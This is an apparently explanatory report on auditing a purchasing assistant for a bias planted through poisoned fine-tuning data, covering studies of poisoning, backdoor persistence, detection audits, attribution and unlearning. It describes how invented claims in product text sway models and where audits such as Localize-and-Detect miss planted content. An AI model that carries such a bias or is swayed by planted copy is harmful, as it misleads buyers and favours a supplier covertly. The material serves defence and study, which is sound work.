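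The preference was usually stronger when the models worked as agents, writing a set of ten files. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess rose to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had chosen Google less often than the controls in single answers, but chose it 16.3 points more often as an agent. Early choices tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for about 90 per cent of its choices in four later files that had no technical need to match. If the purchasing assistant compares quotations and drafts orders over several steps, the company should test the whole process as well as single questions.

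Catal and colleagues warn that their results don't show that anyone intended the bias. Their controls account for a provider's general popularity, but a model might still favour Google because its training data included more of Google's documentation.

### How product wording affects the choice

A supplier can also influence an unbiased assistant through what it writes in a quotation. Chu and Hou kept the products identical and added sales copy to an unknown brand's description, but left the known brand's description neutral. Without the copy, the unknown brand won about 4 per cent of the time. The table shows its share of wins with three kinds of copy.

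| Copy added for the unknown brand | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of expert or clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Claims that other customers like it | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
| Claims that stock is running out | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |

The evidence was invented, and the models could not check it. Across all three models, such claims had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Stronger claims worked even better on GPT-4o-mini, but they cut the unknown brand's success with Claude Sonnet to 9 per cent. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that mentioning other customers raised a product's recommendation rate, while claims of scarcity or exclusivity lowered it.

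Rewriting a description without adding facts has a much smaller effect. Monaco and colleagues tried three such rewrites, including clearer headings and a more authoritative tone, and a page gained only 0.02 places on average. Allouah and colleagues had a language model improve product descriptions without inventing features, which raised a product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model made the purchases. The change wasn't statistically significant in three-quarters of their cases, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

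If buyers notice that the assistant often recommends A, the cause may be A's sales copy or a bias in the model's weights. To find out which, the company can swap the names between quotations. If the preference follows the name, the cause is probably in the weights, and if it follows the text, the company should look at what A writes. The four quotations should also make equally strong claims. When nine unknown brands all cited invented evidence, the models Chu and Hou tested went back to recommending the known brand in 94 per cent of trials.

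### Telling a planted bias from an ordinary one

Comparing the assistant with its base model shows whether its preferences have changed, but ordinary training can change them too. Parikh tested three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. He had each copy choose from a short list that included the brand models usually name and the brand they usually pick when giving advice. Training on instruction-response pairs mostly left the choice unchanged. Direct preference optimisation then shifted it towards the brand models usually pick when giving advice, by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models.

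The preference data contained almost no comparisons of brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers from one of the datasets, Parikh's search found only three in which the better answer named the favoured brand and one in which the worse answer did. Choices unrelated to brands also shifted. Asked to choose a sauce, one model said pesto 5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 67 per cent after preference optimisation.

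Parikh suspects that the models used to judge the answers passed on their own preferences. In the one dataset with a single judge, preference optimisation shifted choices 8 points towards the brands that judge preferred, with a wide margin of error. All three models came from the same laboratory and had similar training, so other methods might cause smaller shifts. Still, the result shows that a change from the base model is not proof of poisoning on its own.

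A model given the same training without the suspect data, as in a leave-one-source-out comparison, is a better reference than the base model. Suppose the base model recommends A in 22 per cent of cases, a model trained without the contractor's batch in 27 per cent and the finished assistant in 40 per cent. The assistant recommends A 18 points more often than the base model, but five of those points come from the rest of the fine-tuning, so the contractor's batch accounts for 13.

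A company that bought the finished assistant may have neither reference. It can use unrelated models as controls, as Catal and colleagues did, but those models differ from the assistant in many ways. If most models share a preference for a famous brand, that preference is probably ordinary. A strong preference for a regional adhesives maker that no other model favours deserves investigation, especially if it applies only to packaging and A is the supplier that would benefit. But the test can't show who caused the bias or whether it was deliberate.

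### Localize-and-Detect

The paired test requires the auditor to know which kind of request to make and which names to count. Sun and colleagues designed *Localize-and-Detect* for an auditor who knows neither. The method needs access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, but not to their weights or the training data.

The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. The researchers assembled 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and at every position the auditor records the probabilities each gives to the next token. If p is the fine-tuned model's distribution and q the base model's, the method measures the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

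D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p(v) × log[p(v)/m(v)] over all possible tokens v. D is zero when the two models agree completely and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when they share no possible tokens. A task's score is D averaged over the positions in each continuation and then over the task's prompts. The three tasks with the highest scores go on to the second stage.

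Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, so the second stage looks for repeated content. Each model writes up to 90 responses for each of the three tasks, three for each prompt. The auditor collects every string of one to six words that appears in at least three of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's. A response counts towards a string c only if c includes a meaningful word that appears neither in that response's prompt nor in any of the base model's responses to the task. The score for task r is

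S(r) = the largest value, over all such strings c, of (responses that count towards c) / (all responses)

If S(r) is at least 0.60 for any of the three tasks, the audit reports poisoning, names the task with the highest score and lists the most suspicious strings.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones that planted a name, place, animal, year or complete sentence in one kind of writing. The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models, the main set, and 61 of the 108 Qwen models.

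Many of the misses were weak attacks. Only 53 of the Llama models met the researchers' standard for a successful attack, which was to produce the planted content in at least 60 per cent of responses on the targeted task. The audit named the right task for 45 of them, and when the researchers supplied the right task, the second stage detected 49. But a rise in supplier A's share from 27 to 40 per cent would be worth a lot to A and still fall far short of the 60 per cent standard.

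The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had made that model use "make sure" in most of its summaries of dialogues. With only 30 models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 17 per cent. Sun and colleagues designed two of the filtering rules after looking at false alarms on their clean models, so the rate might be higher on new models.

The first stage keeps false alarms down. When the researchers skipped it and ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The first stage works less well when the clean data covers more of the candidate tasks. For 12 poisoned models, expanding the clean data from 20 tasks to 40 or 100 reduced the number of correct reports from eight to two or fewer. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight but took about three times as much computation.

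Access to the models' internal states didn't help much without a clean reference. Using the change in attention outputs from the base model, the auditor ranked the targeted task in the top three for 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 using token probabilities. When the auditor could also measure the average change in clean fine-tuned models, it ranked the task in the top three every time using internal signals, so companies have good reason to keep a clean fine-tuned model for comparison.

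Sun and colleagues also ran the trigger scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues on 18 of the poisoned models. It flagged none of them, but the text it extracted from every one included fragments of the planted content. An auditor who can run the scanner could search the extracted text for suppliers' names, although finding one would be weak evidence if the clean data mentions the same suppliers.

### The familiar-name blind spot

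*Localize-and-Detect* ignores strings that the base model already uses on the same task. Without its comparisons with the base model, the second stage would have flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. But ignoring these strings can also hide a planted word that the base model often uses. In one model, the planted word "Birds" appeared in 92 per cent of the poems, and the audit missed it because the base model also wrote about birds. Overall, it missed two of the three successful attacks that used this word.

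A well-known supplier would benefit from the same rule. If the base model recommends A 27 per cent of the time, A's name will almost certainly appear in at least one of its 90 responses, so the audit will ignore the name even if the fine-tuned assistant recommends A every time. Even a supplier that the base model mentions in only 1 per cent of responses has about a 60 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

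The audit also can't count a name as new if it appears in the prompt, which rules out all four names when a buyer pastes in four quotations and asks which to accept. It might still detect the attack through another phrase in the poisoned answers. Of the 64 models the audit caught in the second stage, it caught 15 only through words other than the planted content, such as "shiny" in poems meant to mention a Central American country. An attacker who copied the style of the clean answers would leave less of this evidence.

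The bias might not get past the first stage. Suppose the base model gives supplier A a probability of 27 per cent and the assistant gives it 40 per cent, and each divides the rest evenly among suppliers B, C and D. At the token where the supplier's name begins, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models is only about 0.0095. If they differed nowhere else in a 64-token continuation, the task's average would be about 0.00015. The task could still reach the top three if fine-tuning had changed the model's output on the other tasks even less, but that seems unlikely for a model trained on 1,000 examples.

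The targeted task also has to be among the candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight. Their candidates exclude tasks with a fixed set of answers, so choosing one of four suppliers wouldn't be on the list. A company should add its own tasks, with separate entries for packaging, adhesives and other types of goods. It should write the requests for each task in several styles, because rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34.

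Counting recommendations avoids the familiar-name problem because it compares how often each model chooses A instead of checking whether the name is new. A company could therefore use *Localize-and-Detect* to look for unexpected advertisements and the paired test to look for a preference among suppliers it already knows.

### The limits of asking questions

Lamerton and Roger found that audits that relied on questioning a model detected almost nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured. A purchasing company has an easier job because it has a list of suppliers and can count how often the model recommends each one. But each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so a wider search requires more answers from the model. For example, testing four suppliers on 20 types of goods requires 80 comparisons.

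Keeping the total risk near 5 per cent means testing each comparison at 0.05/80, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 3.42. Detecting a rise from 25 to 40 per cent then takes about 345 independent answers for each type of goods instead of 150, or 6,900 from each model. Detecting a rise from 25 to 30 per cent would take nearly 58,000 from each model. A company with a smaller budget could start with the goods on which it spends most, since a supplier has most to gain from bias there.

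Testing with more questions won't reveal a trigger-based backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The company can include passages from suppliers' real quotations in some tests, but the new quotations it writes to keep the choice fair may omit the trigger.

A customer who can reach the assistant only through an online service can still run the name-swapping part of the test. If the assistant picks A in far more than 25 per cent of choices between equally good quotations, its advice is skewed, whether or not someone planted the bias. To find the source of the bias, the customer would need the seller to run the same requests on the base model and on a version trained without the suspect data.

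## Tracing and removing a bias that has been found

Suppose the paired test finds that the purchasing assistant recommends supplier A in 40 per cent of cases, while a clean reference model does so in 27 per cent. Retraining the assistant at once is tempting, but it could overwrite the evidence, and it would bring the bias back if the altered pairs were still in the data. A safer order is:

1. Stop the affected recommendations. A script can pick at random among the best-rated suppliers while the assistant goes on summarising quotations.
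2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the weights, adapters, standing instructions, datasets, training settings, checkpoints and logs of past recommendations to storage that nobody can overwrite, and record a hash of each file.
3. Confirm the bias with a paired test on new requests.
4. Trace it to a source.
5. Remove it.
6. Retest the repaired assistant, again on new requests.
7. Review decisions that people have already made on its advice.

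The bias needs to be confirmed on new requests, because the largest of many differences is usually partly due to chance and shrinks when measured again. The investigators should have no dealings with the suppliers, and the company shouldn't alert the contractor until the copies are safe.

### Tracing with records

If the company has provenance records for its fine-tuning data, tracing the bias takes very little work. It can count the recommendations in the data by source and writer, then train a model without the suspect source to check whether the bias goes away.

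Even good records may not show which pairs were altered. Writer W-07 recommended A in 15 of 20 pairs, and about five of those would have recommended A without tampering. Unless the contractor kept signed originals, nobody can tell which ten or so were altered. The company would do better to drop all of W-07's pairs, or the whole batch, than to guess.

### Training-data attribution

Without records, a company can try training-data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The direct way is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but a dataset of 1,000 examples would need 1,000 training runs. The effect of one example would also often be smaller than the random variation between runs.

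Most methods use gradients instead. The gradient of an example's loss lists how much that loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. If g_z is the gradient for training example z, g_t the gradient for a test answer t, and η the learning rate, one training step on z lowers the loss on t by approximately

η × (g_t · g_z)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A large positive value means training on z made the test answer more probable. The method adds up or averages these values over checkpoints saved during training, then ranks the examples.

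Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, tested tracing methods on planted opinions. They added 50 negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to a public instruction dataset, did the same for abortion, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. An older gradient method, LESS, ranked 44 per cent of the Biden examples in its top fifth, compared with 20 per cent expected from a random ranking. Their method ranked more than 60 per cent there. It compares the whole spread of values with and without an example, so it can detect an example that mattered at only a few points in training. Its scores also varied 64 per cent less between training runs than those of LESS. The researchers used gradients from 100 checkpoints, which a company would have to save during training.

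At that rate, the top 200 of the purchasing assistant's 1,000 pairs would include about six of the ten altered ones. Someone would then have to pick them out from the other 194.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports better results with poisoned summaries that needed no trigger. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the top fifth of examples by score contained between 71 and 86 per cent of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Automatic checks for specific faults, such as a cheerful summary of a gloomy article, then narrowed this shortlist. The checks reportedly found 84 to 94 per cent of the poison, but they could only find what was on the shortlist. If that figure is a share of the shortlisted poison, the method found roughly 60 to 80 per cent overall. Calculating the scores took 14 minutes for smaller models and about three hours for larger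 ones.

A method tested in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) picked out 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones almost without error. But harmful answers differ a lot from ordinary ones, while the altered purchasing pairs look like honest recommendations of A. An honest pair that names A makes A more probable in the same way as one written for a bribe. A perfect attribution method would therefore rank all 70 recommendations of A near the top, honest and altered alike, and a text search for A could produce the same list in seconds.

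*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also found that redundant examples and distractors make attribution less accurate. The purchasing dataset has both. The ten altered pairs teach the same thing, so removing one changes little, and the 60 honest recommendations of A are easy to confuse with them. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies of language models have found that influence scores correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove the examples. A company should use the ranking to decide which examples to read, and retrain without the suspicious ones before it blames anyone.

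### DebugLM

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, built tracing into the model itself. They gave each training dataset a tag and trained the model on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary request and answer, and the other added a debug token at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. This training in effect plants a deliberate, harmless backdoor, so a developer who later puts the debug token before a request gets an answer followed by a dataset tag.

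The researchers tested DebugLM on two models with 8 billion parameters each and five datasets. Its tag was right for about 96 per cent of answers on average. On the hardest dataset, which covers common misconceptions, it was right for 85 per cent with one model and 90 per cent with the other. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which read only the finished answers, did slightly better, at about 98 per cent. DebugLM had an advantage over methods that compare text when answers were a single letter, because those methods had almost no text to compare.

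The method has to be in place before training, so it can't help with an assistant that already exists. With the debug token, the Llama model took 1.46 seconds to answer instead of 0.95. Its score on a general knowledge test was 52.1 per cent, compared with 58.6 for the base model, while the Qwen model lost only 1.4 points. Mo and colleagues don't give this score for a model trained on the same data without tags, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning data rather than the tags. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to produce false tags.

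The DebugLM paper includes no test on a planted bias, and the method may not work well on this one. The paper's five datasets cover very different subjects, such as medical advice and invented authors, so the subject of an answer is usually enough to show which dataset it came from. In the purchasing dataset, all three sources recommend the same suppliers. Of the 70 recommendations of A, 36 came from staff, 25 from the contractor and nine from the public dataset. If the model couldn't tell the sources' styles apart, the most probable tag for a recommendation of A would be the staff's, at 51 per cent, and the company would wrongly blame its staff.

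Comparing tags across suppliers would be more useful. The contractor's tag would have a probability of 36 per cent when the assistant recommends A, but only about 21 per cent when it recommends one of the others.

### Dropping an adapter or retraining

| Remedy | What has to exist beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adapter | A separate adapter | Loses everything else the adapter learned |
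| Retrain from a clean checkpoint without the source | The checkpoint, and data labelled by source | Any poison left in the data restores the bias |
| Retrain one shard | A model built from shards | Can lower accuracy on hard tasks |
| Unlearn the poisoned examples | A list of those examples | May hide the bias, or push too far the other way |
| Train further on clean data | Clean examples of the same kind of request | Unreliable with unrelated data |

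Dropping an adapter is the fastest remedy. This removes everything the adapter's training data taught the model, including what the company's staff taught it about choosing suppliers, so it works best as a stopgap. It can't remove a preference in the base model.

Retraining without the bad source is the most dependable remedy, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if some poisoned examples remain unidentified, because the new model learns from them again. That is a good reason to remove the whole source rather than only the examples known to be poisoned. Retraining must also start from a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on that source.

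Retraining a large model can be expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a cheaper method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. As in shard-and-aggregate, the developer trains one model per shard and the models vote. But each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before every slice. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before its slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

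Splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made retraining 4.63 times as fast as full retraining after eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast after 18 deletions from a set of images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the method was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by more than 19 points, although starting from a pre-trained model greatly reduced the drop in accuracy.

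Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to handle people's requests to delete their data, and left poisoning outside their scope. It works well for removing poisoned data if each source has its own shard, because the company then has to retrain only one model. For an adapter trained on 1,000 pairs, though, full retraining takes so little compute that SISA isn't worth the trouble. A company can still use one part of SISA by training on its least trusted source last and keeping the checkpoint from just before.

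### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should use the word only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. Many methods only stop a model from giving a particular answer. The paper cites work in which what a model seemed to have forgotten came back after a little more fine-tuning, or after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A company should therefore test the exact version its buyers will use, and again after each update.

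Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. It removed 85 per cent of the planted behaviour and hardly changed the quality of summaries. SISA removed 76 per cent, and full retraining, which they treat as the upper limit, removed all of it. On their smaller models, gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. On larger models, each round of unlearning took about eight minutes, compared with several hours for retraining.

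Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples, and none could undo every type of attack on image classifiers and language models. They conclude that these methods offer limited benefit over retraining. The two studies used different attacks, and Thota and Nilizadeh counted a behaviour as removed if the summaries passed their automatic checks. Yoon and colleagues criticise that kind of measure because a model can pass without resembling a retrained one.

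Gradient ascent has a further problem when the model is choosing among suppliers and A should keep a fair share of the recommendations. Each step on a recommendation of A lowers A's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of A. This factor rises from 0.6 when p is 40 per cent to 0.9 when p is 10 per cent, so the push gets stronger as A's share falls, and nothing makes it stop at the fair share of 27 per cent. To know when to stop, the company would have to keep comparing A's share with its share in a clean reference model, and a company that had a good one could use that model instead.

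### Whether planted preferences survive further training

Further training on clean data is attractive because the company doesn't have to find the poison. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this may not be enough. The researchers pre-trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. In one attack, the poison was short conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson's. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and kept ten questions about each pair for testing.

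The researchers then trained the models on clean instruction-response pairs and with direct preference optimisation. The poisoned models still favoured the planted products more often than clean models did. Another attack, which made models produce gibberish after a trigger, persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, but the researchers didn't test product preferences with so little poisoned data.

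In 2026, Graf and colleagues removed most of the bias with clean fine-tuning, using three of the same brand pairs. At their highest dose, also 0.1 per cent, their two largest models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 per cent of the effect. When the poison was plain text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the largest model kept no measurable effect. It isn't clear why the two studies differ, though they used different clean data. Both measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, which doesn't show how often a chatbot would recommend the brand.

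The evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is also mixed. Zhang's poisoned agents still ran an attacker's command after clean training. Zhang also cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived clean safety training. But in the 2024 pre-training study, safety training overwrote a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests.

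These experiments mostly concern poison from pre-training. The closest result for a bias planted in fine-tuning comes from Chaudhari and colleagues' work on reasoning traces, where further fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened the attack. This may be because nothing in the clean data contradicted the planted recommendation. If so, training on more explanations of delivery terms would hardly change the assistant's preference for A, while training on a few hundred new recommendations, split evenly among the four suppliers, should bring A's share closer to 25 per cent. The new recommendations could also strengthen a preference tied to some feature of the poisoned pairs, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

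### Student models and past orders

Repairing the assistant does not fix a student model that has already learned from its answers, because the student has its own weights. The student may even be more biased than its teacher. The company should search its training records for every model and dataset that used the assistant's outputs, and ask customers whether they have trained any models on them. It should run a separate paired test on each student, including on tasks that the teacher's data didn't cover. The safest repair is to retrain the student on answers from the repaired assistant. Deleting only the answers that name A may not be enough, since a student can also learn the preference from answers that never mention A.

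Past orders are harder to correct. Suppose the biased assistant made 2,000 recommendations, 800 of them for A, and a clean model would have recommended A about 540 times. Roughly 260 recommendations were then due to the bias, but the company can't tell which ones, because a clean model would often have chosen A too. The company can start with the largest orders and the contracts it can still cancel, and compare A's price and lead time with the other quotations from that day. If it sells the assistant to others, those customers need the affected dates and version numbers to check their own orders.

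### With records and separate adapters

In this version of the example, the company has a record of where each batch came from and a separate adapter for each purpose. It switches off the recommendation adapter and leaves the summary adapter running. On 150 new requests, the old recommendation adapter recommends A in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for a reference adapter trained without the contractor's batch.

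Counting by writer takes a few minutes and points to W-07. The data manager asks the contractor for every signed revision of W-07's pairs, and these show that an editor changed ten of the pairs. The reference adapter can go into service the same day because it was never trained on the contractor's data. The company retests it on each type of goods and hires someone else to write replacements for the 60 lost recommendations.

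The summary adapter was trained on the contractor's other pairs, so the company also checks whether it describes A's quotations more favourably. The log lists one student model, a smaller one for phones, which the company retrains.

### With pooled, unlabelled data

Suppose someone merges all 1,000 of a company's fine-tuning pairs into one file without source labels and trains a single adapter on it. The company can't remove the supplier recommendations alone, so it has to block requests for suppliers or switch off the whole adapter. Its test confirms the bias, but 70 of the 240 recommendations in the file are for supplier A, which could easily be chance. Attribution returns mostly the same 70 pairs.

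Training on random halves of the data wouldn't help much either, since each half would probably contain about five of the altered pairs. The best hope is to find an old email with the contractor's original delivery attached. Staff could match its text against the merged file and restore the labels.

The company can remove the bias even if it never learns who planted it. A script picks a new supplier for each of the 240 requests, at random from those with the best rating, and staff write new explanations, which takes 20 hours at five minutes each. The company then retrains from the base model and tests the result. If the assistant still favours A, the cause may be in the other 760 pairs, and the company will have to replace those too. It can't make the contractor pay for any of this, and if it has used the contractor's pairs in other products, it has no list of those products to check.
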